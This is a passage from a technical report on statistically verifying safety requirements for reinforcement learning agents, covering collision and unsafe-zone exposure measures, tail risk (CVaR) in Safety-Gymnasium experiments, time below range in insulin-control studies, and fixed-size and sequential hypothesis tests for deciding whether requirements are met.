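| Targeted verification | 19 in 250 | 7.6% | 11.0% |

The printed internal rate of 7.56% does not correspond to a whole number of collisions, so it may be a misprint or an average over several batches. If the true count was 75 or 76, the difference does not matter, because the bound is below 10% for both counts. The binomial formula does not apply to the 5.8% from model checking, which is not a count of collisions.

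For random layouts, both sets of trials support the claim that fewer than 10% of missions end in a collision, but the targeted trials don't support it for starts close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues did not list SR3 among the failed requirements for these starts, presumably because the observed collision rate, 7.6%, is below 10%. However, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 11.0%. Bringing that upper bound below 10% would have required 16 or fewer collisions in 250 trials, or about 450 trials at the same observed rate.

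The targeted trials don't clearly show that starting near the obstacle makes a collision more likely either. Their observed collision rate is 2.2 percentage points higher than in the general trials, with a standard error of about 2.0 points.

Even a rate that meets SR3 can mean frequent accidents. At 100 missions a day with random layouts, a collision rate of 5.4% would damage about five vehicles a day, or more than seven at the upper bound. SR3 is meant to protect the people who retrieve those vehicles, so the operator would need to judge whether that many retrievals a day is acceptable.

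## Time in unsafe zones

A collision ends the York vehicle's mission, but the vehicle can drive through an unsafe zone and still deliver its goods. The harm depends on how long it stays inside, so testers need a number from each trial instead of a yes or no. If a trial lasts T steps and u_t is the distance to the centre of the nearest zone at step t, the time in unsafe zones is

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[u_t<0.2]$$

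The indicator **1**[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A step inside two overlapping zones counts once, as it does in the penalty that Imrie and colleagues used for training. Tetteh and Fleming explain that in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, by contrast, the cost of a step is the sum over all the kinds of violation that the task tracks, so a robot that knocks a vase while inside a hazard can incur a cost of 2 in one step. A total cost of 20 on such a task therefore does not necessarily mean 20 steps in hazards.

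### Ways to measure exposure

Total time is only one way to measure exposure, as two invented trials show. In trial 1, the vehicle drives for 180 steps and spends 18 of them in a single visit to a zone, staying 0.02 inside the edge. In trial 2, it drives for 60 steps and passes through six zones, spending two steps in each at a depth of 0.15.

| Measure | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
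| Total time | 18 steps | 12 steps | Damage that builds up at a steady rate |
| Share of trial time | 10% | 20% | Continuous operation with no natural end |
| Longest unbroken stay | 18 steps | 2 steps | Damage that fades between visits, such as overheating |
| Number of entries | 1 | 6 | Harm from each crossing, such as a jolt at the edge |
| Time weighted by depth | 0.36 | 1.8 | Damage that is worse near the centre |

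Trial 1 is worse by total time and longest stay, and trial 2 is worse by the other three measures.

The last row multiplies each step by its depth, which assumes that harm grows in proportion to depth. If the physics is known, testers can add up a dose instead:

$$\text{dose}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(u_t)\,\Delta t$$

Here r(u) is the harm per second at distance u and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. Radiation from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so a vehicle 0.05 from the source receives 16 times the dose per second that it would at 0.2. A dose also includes exposure outside the zone, which a count of steps inside the zone leaves out.

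SR2 limits the total time spent in unsafe zones, which suits the hazard study's concern with cumulative exposure. But Imrie and colleagues do not specify what the zones contain. If a zone contained a magnet that could wipe a data tape in a single step, the closest approach to the magnet would matter more than the total time.

### How many missions exceed the limit

The internal trials gave a mean of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones, against a limit of 20. Every mission over the limit spends at least 21 steps in zones. If a share p of missions are over the limit, the mean must therefore be at least 21p, whatever happens in the others. It follows that

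$$p\le\frac{15.94}{21}\approx 0.759$$

This is an instance of Markov's inequality, which uses the mean of a quantity that can't be negative to limit how often it exceeds a given value. The table shows three invented sets of 1,000 missions. Each set has a total of 15,940 steps in unsafe zones.

| Missions and their time in zones | Mean | Share over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 940 with 16 steps, 60 with 15 | 15.94 | 0% |
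| 63 with 250 steps, 1 with 190, 936 with none | 15.94 | 6.4% |
| 759 with 21 steps, 1 with 1, 240 with none | 15.94 | 75.9% |

Real missions are unlikely to look like any of these sets, but the mean alone isn't enough to rule them out. The second set would probably do the most damage, because 64 loads spend all or nearly all of the mission in an unsafe zone.

Testers can fix this directly by counting the missions that exceed 20 steps. Each mission then either meets SR2 or doesn't, so they can use the same binomial intervals as for success rates. If SR2 allowed at most 5% of missions to exceed 20 steps, up to 38 such missions in 1,000 trials would support the requirement at 95% confidence. If the York team kept the total for each trial, it could make this count without running new trials.

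*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods by the share of episodes that stayed within a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, a Goal task with a simple robot, CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which limits the mean cost, kept 25.8% of episodes within the limit. EVO, which models extreme costs, kept 98.8% within it, and the paper's own method, also called SteinGate, kept 98.7%. The average reward in the episodes within the limit was 19.21 for CPO, 3.68 for EVO and 9.77 for SteinGate, so EVO and SteinGate had almost the same safety record but very different performance. The figures come from the last fifth of training, when the policies were still changing, so a frozen policy could do better or worse.

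Counting the trials that exceed the limit treats 21 steps and 250 steps as the same failure. Chemingui and colleagues do this deliberately, because they consider the size of the excess secondary once a trial has exceeded its limit. That is reasonable if the goods are ruined at the limit. But the York hazard study reports only a substantial risk from around 20 steps, and a load that spends 200 steps in an unsafe zone is presumably in more danger than one that spends 21.

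### Trials that end early

A vehicle that crashes after 20 steps can't spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. Crashing therefore tends to lower both the mean time in unsafe zones and the number of missions over the limit.

Suppose policy A reaches the goal in all 100 trials, taking 100 steps each time. It spends 12 steps in unsafe zones in 80 of the trials and 24 steps in the other 20. Policy B drives the same way, except that it crashes at step 20 in half of each group of trials, after spending 3 steps in unsafe zones.

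| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time in zones | 14.4 steps | 8.7 steps |
| Trials over 20 steps | 20% | 10% |
| Mean time in trials that arrived | 14.4 steps | 14.4 steps |
| Steps in zones as a share of all steps | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Trials over 20 steps or with a crash | 20% | 60% |

Policy B differs from policy A only in that it crashes half the time, yet it looks safer by the first two measures. The other three rows show possible remedies.

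Reporting the time separately for each outcome removes the advantage in this example because crashes are equally likely in both kinds of trial. In practice, a policy is more likely to crash on crowded layouts, so the trials in which the vehicle arrives are the easier ones and their mean time in unsafe zones is too low. If the time is divided by the trial's duration instead, a vehicle can lower its share by waiting outside the zones. Neither method shows that policy B crashes more often, so the collision rate needs to be reported with either one.

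If a crash counts as a violation, no policy can improve its figure by crashing. But that single figure combines two harms, so a vehicle that crashes often can fail the requirement on zone time without ever entering a zone. This still seems the best of the three options for a safety requirement, provided the report also gives time in zones by outcome so that readers can see which harm is responsible.

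Crashes have little effect on the York vehicle's mean time in zones. Even if every mission that ended in a collision had recorded no time in zones, the other missions in the internal trials would average about 17.2 steps. Empty batteries could matter more. They ended about 32% of internal trials, and a vehicle that stops inside a zone leaves its goods there until someone fetches them. Counting stops at step 250, so the recorded time could be far below the real exposure. Testers should mark any trial that ends with the vehicle inside a zone and treat it as a violation unless they know how quickly someone would retrieve the goods.

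Ending trials early can also cause results to cluster near zero cost or at the limit, which Chemingui and colleagues note makes it harder to fit a standard statistical curve to the tail. The methods below don't require fitting such a curve.

### Quantiles and Wilks's 59 trials

The 95% quantile of zone time describes the trials near the upper end. It is the smallest number of steps that at least 95% of missions do not exceed. The repaired SR2 would require this quantile to be at most 20 steps.

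The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 how to bound a quantile without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. If the agent spends at most 20 steps in unsafe zones in each of 59 independent trials, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that it does so in at least 95% of missions, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The same arithmetic applies to 59 trials without a collision. With Wilks's result, testers don't have to choose the limit in advance, because the largest value in the 59 trials is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 95% quantile.

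With more trials, testers can discard some of the largest values. The second largest value from 93 trials gives the same guarantee, and so does the 39th largest from 1,000. For the York vehicle, testers sort the 1,000 internal totals and take the 39th largest. If it is 20 or less, at most 38 missions exceeded the limit, which matches the result from the count.

The test with 59 trials is quick to run but often rejects good policies. A policy that stays within the limit in 98% of missions has only about a 30% chance of passing, and one that does so in 99% has a 55% chance. Running another 59 trials after a failure gives an unacceptable policy another chance to pass by luck. A pass also places no limit on the exposure in the remaining 5% of missions.

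### The average of the worst trials

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures how bad those remaining missions are. For a share α, it is the average cost of the worst α of trials. If F⁻¹(q) is the q quantile of the cost, then

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(q)\,dq$$

With 100 trials and α = 0.1, the usual estimate of CVaR is the average of the ten highest costs. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, a policy has no cost in 90 of 100 trials and a cost of 100 in the other ten, so its mean cost is 10 and its CVaR is 100.

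CVaR is always at least as large as the mean, and for α = 0.1 it is at most ten times the mean if no costs are negative. The worst tenth of the York vehicle's internal trials must therefore have averaged between 15.94 and 159.4 steps in unsafe zones.

A limit on CVaR is stricter than the same limit on the corresponding quantile. If the worst tenth of missions average no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, then at least 90% of missions stay within 20. The reverse does not hold. One policy that Tetteh and Fleming tested kept 94% of its episodes within a limit of 25, but its worst tenth averaged 116.2. Because CVaR is an average, a policy can still meet a CVaR limit of 20 with an occasional trial at five times the limit. For example, if the worst tenth consists of nine trials with 10 steps and one with 100, it averages 19.

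Papers differ on whether CVaR averages the highest or the lowest outcomes. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) averages the lowest, which makes sense for rewards, where low is bad. If testers applied this definition directly to time in zones, they would get the average time for the safest missions. One of the paper's examples, from 1,000 simulated runs of a model, has a mean of 12.90 and a CVaR of 8.71. A CVaR below the mean is a sign that a program has used the lower tail. Testers with such a program can enter the time outside zones, 250 − C, and subtract the resulting CVaR from 250.

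### A band around the whole distribution

Budde and colleagues use a single inequality to put limits on quantiles, CVaR and the mean together. Let F(x) be the true share of trials with a cost of at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share observed in k independent trials. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than Δ at every value of x, where

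$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

For a single value of x, the margin Δ is the same as Okamoto's margin for a success rate. By the DKW inequality, this margin holds for all values of x at once, so testers can choose which limits or quantiles to report after seeing the results. At 95% confidence, Δ is 0.136 for 100 trials and 0.043 for 1,000.

Testers find limits on a quantile by moving the observed curve up and down by Δ and reading off where each version reaches the chosen share. Budde and colleagues did this for the time a benchmark system spends in a dangerous condition. From 100 runs, they estimated the 30% quantile at 0.13 time units, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.20. From 1,000 runs, the estimate was 0.17, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.19.

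The band is much less useful for the worst trials. Lowering the curve by Δ assumes that a share Δ of trials have the highest possible cost. With 100 trials, that share is 13.6%, so the band can't rule out that the entire worst tenth is at the maximum. Getting Δ below 0.1 takes 185 trials, and a useful bound on CVaR takes far more. If 1,000 York missions all avoided the zones, the band would still allow 4.3% of missions to spend all 250 steps in them, giving an upper bound of about 107 steps on the average for the worst tenth. Reducing that bound to 20 would take about 28,800 missions, even if none of them entered a zone.

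Testers can do better by choosing a cost level x before the trials. If m is the highest possible cost and p is a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of trials above x, then

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)\le x+\frac{p}{\alpha}(m-x)$$

If none of 1,000 missions spends any time in the zones, x = 0 and p is about 0.3%. The bound on the worst tenth is then 7.5 steps, compared with 107 from the DKW band. The DKW bound is larger because the band is equally wide everywhere, even though a share near zero can be estimated much more precisely than one near a half. Both methods need a maximum cost, which the energy supply sets for the York vehicle.

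### Tails of policies trained to limit the mean

Tetteh and Fleming measured how high costs get in the worst episodes when an algorithm limits only the mean cost. They trained five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. PointGoal2 is a harder version of PointGoal1, and in PointButton1 the robot has to touch whichever button is highlighted. They then froze each policy and ran it for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, each on a different layout. For each training run, they computed the mean cost and the CVaR, which is the mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes, and then averaged each measure over the runs.

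In the table, "Lag" marks algorithms that adjust a penalty on cost during training. CPO and FOCOPS include the cost limit in each policy update. The last column, calculated from the two cost figures, shows the share of each run's total cost that came from its ten worst episodes.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ budget | Cost from worst tenth |
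|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 89% |
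| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 45% |

The worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. CPO on PointGoal1 is the clearest case of a policy that looks safe by its mean. Its mean cost of 19 is within the budget, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139. The other 90 averaged less than 6, so a tester who watched a few episodes would probably have seen nothing wrong.

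The table supports the paper's title less strongly than it might seem to. In eight of the nine rows, the mean is already over the budget, so those policies would have failed on the usual measure too. CPO had a low mean, but its reward was only 2.9, about a tenth of what the best algorithms earned. In later experiments on a task called PointPush1, two more algorithms had mean costs within the budget (8 and 20) and worst tenths far above it (76 and 204), but their rewards were about zero. So the navigation policies that passed on the mean and failed in the tail barely did the task.

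Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the tail within the budget by using stronger constraints. They archived 38 training runs of four kinds:

- The agent stops pursuing reward in states from which it expects a violation.
- The agent observes how much of its budget is left and receives a penalty once it has overspent.
- The penalty depends on the costs of the ten most recent episodes.
- The agent learns to predict the whole distribution of future cost and avoids actions with a bad upper tail.

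None of the 17 versions tested after training on PointGoal1 kept the worst tenth within 25. With stronger constraints, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth still averaged more than about 130.

The results were different in locomotion tasks, where a simulated body has to run without exceeding a set speed. On HalfCheetah, the usual SAC-Lag method earned a reward of 3,255, with a mean cost of 308 overall and 597 in the worst tenth of episodes. OQ-SAC, which combines a penalty on tail cost with more adventurous exploration, earned 2,868 with zero cost in every test episode. It also kept the average cost of the worst tenth within the budget in every training run on two other bodies, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth reached 28.3.

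Controlling the tail did not require a tail penalty. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised only the mean also controlled the tail on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Ordinary SAC-Lag did too when Tetteh and Fleming trained it for a mean of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though they did only one training run per setting.

The paper's explanation is that an algorithm can control the tail of the cost distribution when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. With OQ-SAC, all the HalfCheetah episodes examined and 99.5% of the Walker2d episodes stayed within the budget, typically with a high reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high reward. A running robot can hold its speed just below the limit at every step, but a navigating robot may have a hazard between it and its goal. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with these data, because the tail was controlled in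 all of the locomotion tasks and none of the navigation tasks.

They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27 while the average for the worst tenth rose from 40.9 to 82.3 and 176.9. With 16 hazards, that average reached 397.2 and the reward fell to 6.8. The policy for two hazards did not fit the pattern, because it earned no reward. That policy was the one with 94% of episodes within the budget and an average of 116.2 for the worst tenth. Each setting had only one training run, so this policy may simply have failed to learn.

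### How far the tail results can be trusted

Most rows of the main table average three training runs, and one has only a single run. Each run's tail figure is the average of its ten worst episodes. This average tends to fall slightly below the true value, because a small sample often misses the rare episodes with the most time in unsafe zones. With 100 episodes, the DKW band could not certify a safe tail, whatever the results. Such a test can more easily show that a policy is unsafe, since a few episodes with very long times in unsafe zones are direct evidence of harm, and if the mean is clearly over the budget, the tail must be too.

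All the policies ran on the same 100 evaluation seeds. This makes comparisons on the same task fairer, but any unusually difficult layouts among those seeds would have raised every algorithm's tail.

Tetteh and Fleming add up cost until the episode ends, so early endings may affect the locomotion results. A fall ends an episode in the Hopper task, and a robot that falls early has little time to exceed the speed limit. PPO-Lag had a mean cost of only 7.5 on Hopper, but it also earned less than half the reward of SAC-Lag. Short episodes may account for part of the low cost.

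The SteinGate results suggest that safe navigation may be more achievable than these experiments imply. Chemingui and colleagues reported 98.7% of episodes within the same budget on PointGoal1, with a moderate reward, after ten times as many training steps. The CVaR can't be calculated from that figure. The 1.3% of episodes over the budget make up 13% of the worst tenth, and if their cost averaged 200, they alone would push the CVaR above 25. Still, the result raises the possibility that longer training would have produced safer policies in Tetteh and Fleming's tests. CPO also behaved differently in the two studies. It was cautious and earned little reward in one, but was over the budget most of the time in the other, so a result for an algorithm is a poor guide to any particular policy trained with it.

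The York vehicle drives among eight zones like those in PointGoal1. On that task, the worst tenth averaged between 2.3 and 7.3 times the mean for the five algorithms. If the same range held for the York vehicle, its worst tenth of missions would average roughly 37 to 117 steps in zones, well over the 20 that concerned the hazard analysts. This estimate is rough because a York mission ends at the first goal and lasts at most 250 steps. The York team could calculate the real figure in a few minutes from the totals for each trial.

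### Time below range in blood glucose control

Doctors already use a measure of this kind, with agreed limits, for people with diabetes who take insulin. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness. The unsafe zone is a range of glucose values, and a wearable sensor records when the patient enters it. The *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* defines time below range as the proportion of time spent below the target range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

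*Time in range*, a review of these measures, lists the targets that an international group of specialists recommended in 2019:

| Patients | Below 70 mg/dL | Below 54 mg/dL | Above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes | Under 4% of the time | Under 1% | Under 25% |
| Frail patients | Under 1% | No separate target listed | No target at this level |

Four per cent of a day is about 58 minutes, and one per cent is about 14 minutes. The separate limit at 54 mg/dL accounts for how low glucose falls without a weighting formula, so nobody has to decide how many minutes at 65 mg/dL are as harmful as one minute at 50. Designers of the York vehicle could do the same by adding a shorter time limit for the area near the centre of a zone. Limits also depend on who or what is exposed, as the stricter target for frail patients shows.

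*GUIDE* (2026) applies these measures to five reinforcement learning algorithms that recommend insulin doses and snacks to people with type 1 diabetes. In the simulated tests, a model trained on each of 25 people's past data predicted how that person's glucose would respond. The results are averages over repeated simulated days. Mean time below 70 mg/dL was under 1% for all five algorithms, so on average they met both the 4% target and the stricter one for frail patients. On average they also met the 1% target for time below 54 mg/dL, since time below 70 includes time below 54.

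These targets apply to individual patients, however, so a mean has the same problem here as the York mean. If the mean over 25 people is just under 1%, as many as six could be at 4% or more. For this reason, clinical studies often count the patients who meet a target. *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients*, a study of a commercial insulin pump that adjusts its own dose, reports a mean time below range of 1.7% after 12 weeks, with every participant below 4%. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* followed children with type 1 diabetes and found that 27% met the 4% target at the start and 42% after two years.

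A share of time also doesn't show how long each low lasts. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) tests a controller on virtual adults and averages the time below 70 over 14 simulated days. Four per cent of 14 days is more than 13 hours, which could be just under an hour of low glucose every day or a single 13-hour low. The single long low would be far more dangerous. Reporting the longest unbroken period below 70 would show the difference.

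A controller can keep time below range short by giving too little insulin. One of the five algorithms in *GUIDE* kept glucose in the target range for an average of 71.4% of the time, just above the recommended 70%. Glucose was below range for under 1% of the time, so it must have been above 180 mg/dL for more than 27% of the time, which exceeds the 25% target. The reported spread around the 71.4% average was 28.4 percentage points, so most of the results cannot have been close to that average.

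## Deciding whether the requirements are met

The York team's plan compares the observed success rate with the required 60% without allowing for sampling error. In 1,000 trials, a vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would pass about half the time, and one with a true rate of 58%, which breaches SR1, would pass about one time in ten. Testers can control such mistakes by using a statistical test in which the passing mark depends on the number of trials.

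### Burden of proof

In a statistical test, testers start from a default assumption, called the null hypothesis, and reject it only if the results would be improbable under it. For a safety requirement, the null hypothesis is normally that the agent falls short. The test can be wrong in two ways, by passing an unsafe agent or by failing to pass a safe one. The level of the test, often 5%, is the highest chance of passing an unsafe agent that the testers will accept.

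For SR1, the null hypothesis is that the true success rate is 60% or less. Within that range, a high number of successes is most likely at exactly 60%, so testers set the passing mark at the smallest number that an agent with that rate has at most a 5% chance of reaching. For 1,000 trials, the passing mark is 626 successes.

The opposite default is to treat the vehicle as safe until the trials show that it fails. At the same 5% level, the vehicle would then pass with 574 or more successes. The table shows how often vehicles with different true success rates would pass under each rule.

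| Rule for 1,000 trials | True rate 58% | 60% | 62% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe until shown safe (626 or more) | 0.2% | 5% | 36% | 95% |
| York plan (600 or more) | 11% | 51% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Safe until shown unsafe (574 or more) | 66% | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If testers presume that the agent is safe, its developers can improve its chances of passing by running fewer trials. For example, if the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time, a test of ten trials would show a shortfall at the 5% level only if the agent succeeded twice or less. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would pass this test 83% of the time. If testers instead require evidence that the agent is safe, a small test is harder to pass, so the developers have a reason to collect more evidence.

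*CORE-RL* describes a method for customers who buy a policy from an outside supplier. The method requires evidence that the policy is reliable enough, and certifies it only if the upper confidence bound on its failure probability is no higher than the customer can tolerate. The confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be.

This default can also cause harm. If the York vehicle would replace people who carry goods through the zones on foot, rejecting a safe vehicle leaves those people exposed. Testers can account for this by choosing a level other than 5%, as long as they choose it before they see the results.

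### Met, not met or undecided

A vehicle that falls short of the 626 mark may still meet SR1. For example, a vehicle with a true rate of 62% meets the requirement but would fall short in 64% of tests. Budde and colleagues therefore recommend that a program comparing a probability with a threshold give one of three answers: yes if a sound confidence interval lies entirely on the permitted side, no if it lies entirely on the other side, and unknown if it contains the threshold.

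With one-sided 95% bounds and 1,000 trials, SR1 is met at 626 successes or more, not met at 573 or fewer, and undecided in between. The "met" and "not met" verdicts can each use the full 5% level because the vehicle either meets SR1 or doesn't, so only one of them can be wrong.

The York vehicle's 602 successes in 1,000 trials are not enough to decide whether it meets SR1. If its true success rate were exactly 60%, it would still have a 46% chance of at least 602 successes. The general verification trials are also inconclusive, since the same rate would give a 37% chance of 304 or more successes in 500. Pooling the two sets gives 906 successes in 1,500, and the chance of at least that many would still be 39%.

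The targeted trials, which start close to the obstacle, also don't settle whether the vehicle meets SR1. The vehicle succeeded in 144 of 250 trials (57.6%). If its true success rate were 60%, the chance of 144 or fewer successes would be about 24%. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle fails SR1 for these starts, but showing that would have taken 136 or fewer successes. Showing that it meets SR1 would have taken at least 164.

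An undecided result has the same effect on deployment as a failure, because the trials have not shown that the agent meets the requirements. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), for example, the learning algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED" instead of a policy when the final safety check doesn't succeed. Developers still need to distinguish the two results, because "not met" means that they have to change the agent, while "undecided" may only mean that they need more trials.

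### Power and margin

The power of a test is the chance that it passes an agent that really meets the requirement. It depends on how far the agent's true rate p₁ is above the required rate p₀. For a 5% level, the passing mark has to be about 1.645 standard errors above p₀. For 90% power, p₁ has to be about 1.282 standard errors above the passing mark. The gap between p₁ and p₀ must cover both distances, which gives

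$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

| True success rate | Trials for a 90% chance of passing SR1 |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 200 |
| 65% | about 800 |
| 62% | about 5,100 |
| 61% | about 20,500 |
| 60.2% | about 510,000 |

Halving the gap between the true rate and the required rate roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. If the York vehicle's true rate is the 60.2% that the developers observed, 1,000 trials had only about a 6% chance of showing that it meets SR1. Half a million trials may be feasible in a fast simulator, but they would establish a margin of only 0.2 percentage points, which a slightly larger yard could eliminate.

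An agent therefore needs a true success rate comfortably above the threshold. For a 90% chance of passing in 1,000 trials, the vehicle's true rate would need to be about 64.5%. Developers who know the size of the final test can calculate this rate before training and use it as their target. If the success rate in internal trials is then 60.2%, it makes more sense to continue training than to send the policy for verification.

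### Wald's sequential test

Testers don't know the true rate in advance, so they can't tell whether they need 200 trials or 5,000. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories. It uses the results as they come in to determine when to stop testing. The tester picks an unacceptable rate p₀ and a good rate p₁, then keeps a running score of how much better p₁ fits the results than p₀.

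Suppose p₀ is 57%, p₁ is 63%, and the chance of each error should be 5%. A success is more likely at the good rate, so it adds to the score, and a failure subtracts from it:

$$\text{success: } \ln\frac{0.63}{0.57}\approx +0.100, \qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.37}{0.43}\approx -0.150$$

The score starts at 0, and testing continues until it reaches one of two limits:

$$\pm\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx \pm 2.94$$

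The tester accepts the good rate at +2.94 and the unacceptable rate at −2.94. Thirty successes in a row would be enough for the agent to pass, and twenty failures in a row for it to fail.

The limits work because a score of 2.94 means that the results are 19 times as probable at 63% as at 57%. All the sequences of results that end in a pass have a total probability of at most 1 at 63%, so their total probability at 57% is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. This bound is slightly above 5% because Wald's formula treats the score as landing exactly on the limit. In practice, the score usually overshoots the limit a little, which lowers the error.

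For the York vehicle's internal trials, the final score is

$$602\times 0.1001-398\times 0.1503\approx 0.44$$

This score is far inside the limits, so the result is undecided. The published totals don't give the order of successes and failures, so they don't show whether the score reached a limit earlier, at which point a sequential test would have stopped.

By Wald's approximation, this test takes about 350 trials on average if the true rate is 57% or 63%. The average rises to about 580 if the true rate is near 60%, because the evidence then favours neither hypothesis. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 720 trials.

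The test's 5% limit on wrong answers doesn't apply when the true rate is between 57% and 63%. A vehicle with a true rate of 59% would pass about a quarter of the time, even though it breaches SR1. Budde and colleagues call the test sound provided that wrong answers are allowed in this range, known as the indifference region. For a safety requirement, testers should put the whole region above the threshold, for example with p₀ at 60% and p₁ at 65%. With these values, the York results give a final score of −4.96, which is below the lower limit. This score is evidence against a true rate of 65% but doesn't show that the rate is below 60%, so the vehicle would be rejected for lacking a margin above the threshold.

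### Checking the results after every trial

An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only if the number of trials is chosen in advance, so it is invalid to calculate one after every trial and stop once it lies above 60%. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes using the data to choose the number of trials as a well-known form of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.

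The more often testers check their results, the more likely a 95% interval is to exclude the true rate at least once. If they check an interval based on the bell curve after every 100 trials up to 1,000, this happens about 19% of the time. If they check after every trial and never stop, it is certain to happen eventually. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* explains this using the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem which implies that the error of the observed rate, measured in standard errors, has peaks that grow without limit, though extremely slowly. The error therefore eventually exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the fixed distance the interval extends on each side.

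Stopping when the interval is narrow enough causes a similar problem, because the interval's width depends on the observed rate. With the Wald interval, for instance, the test would end after a single trial, because the width is always zero at that point. Budde and colleagues found that only two of ten specialist programs that estimate a probability to a requested precision used a sound method by default.

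A confidence sequence solves the problem by giving an interval for each number of trials, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) shows how to build these intervals so that experimenters can stop at any time, by any rule, or collect more data.

One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who doubts that the true success rate is θ. She starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each trial at odds that would be fair if the rate were θ. If the rate is θ, her average wealth stays at 1 however she bets. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, because otherwise she could stop on reaching 20 and average more than 1. If she reaches 20, testers can reject θ at the 5% level, no matter how many trials it took.

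*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines a confidence sequence as the set of values that such bets have not yet ruled out. Suppose the gambler divides her money evenly among all possible rates and lets each share bet as if its own rate were true. After s successes in n trials, the values of θ that remain are those for which

$$(n+1)\binom{n}{s}\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s} > 0.05$$

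For 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval that remains valid if testers stop at any point runs from 54.7% to 65.6%. It is about 1.8 times as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval, 57.1% to 63.3%, which is valid only if the team fixed the 1,000 trials in advance. Testers who want to check the results only once before the end can instead split the 5% error rate between two ordinary tests, such as 1% at 500 trials and 4% at 1,000.

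### Savings in comparisons of two policies

Two recent sequential testing methods can reduce the number of robot trials needed. Both compare one policy with another rather than with a fixed requirement, so the reductions don't apply directly to SR1.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called STEP in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* The tester sets an error level and a maximum number of trials. For each number of trials up to the maximum, STEP calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials. If the test reaches the maximum without a decision, it returns "Fail To Decide".

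In one experiment, a robot tried to fold a towel 50 times with each of two versions of a policy. The early version succeeded in 56% of trials, and a version trained for longer succeeded in 92%. STEP needed the first 19 to 23 trials of each version to find a difference at the 5% level, depending on the maximum number of trials it allowed for. The trials repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so the result is better evidence about those arrangements than about towels in general. In another experiment, two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of trials, and 100 trials of each were not enough for a decision. The team estimated that confirming a gap of this size would require allowing for a maximum of about 500 trials per policy.

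On three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while two earlier sequential methods needed 554 and 578. The 32% reduction from 578 trials is STEP's largest reported improvement over earlier sequential methods. One of those two methods remains valid for an unlimited number of trials, which makes it slower to decide when the policies perform similarly. In the team's simulations, applying a standard fixed-size test after every trial raised its rate of false findings above the permitted level.

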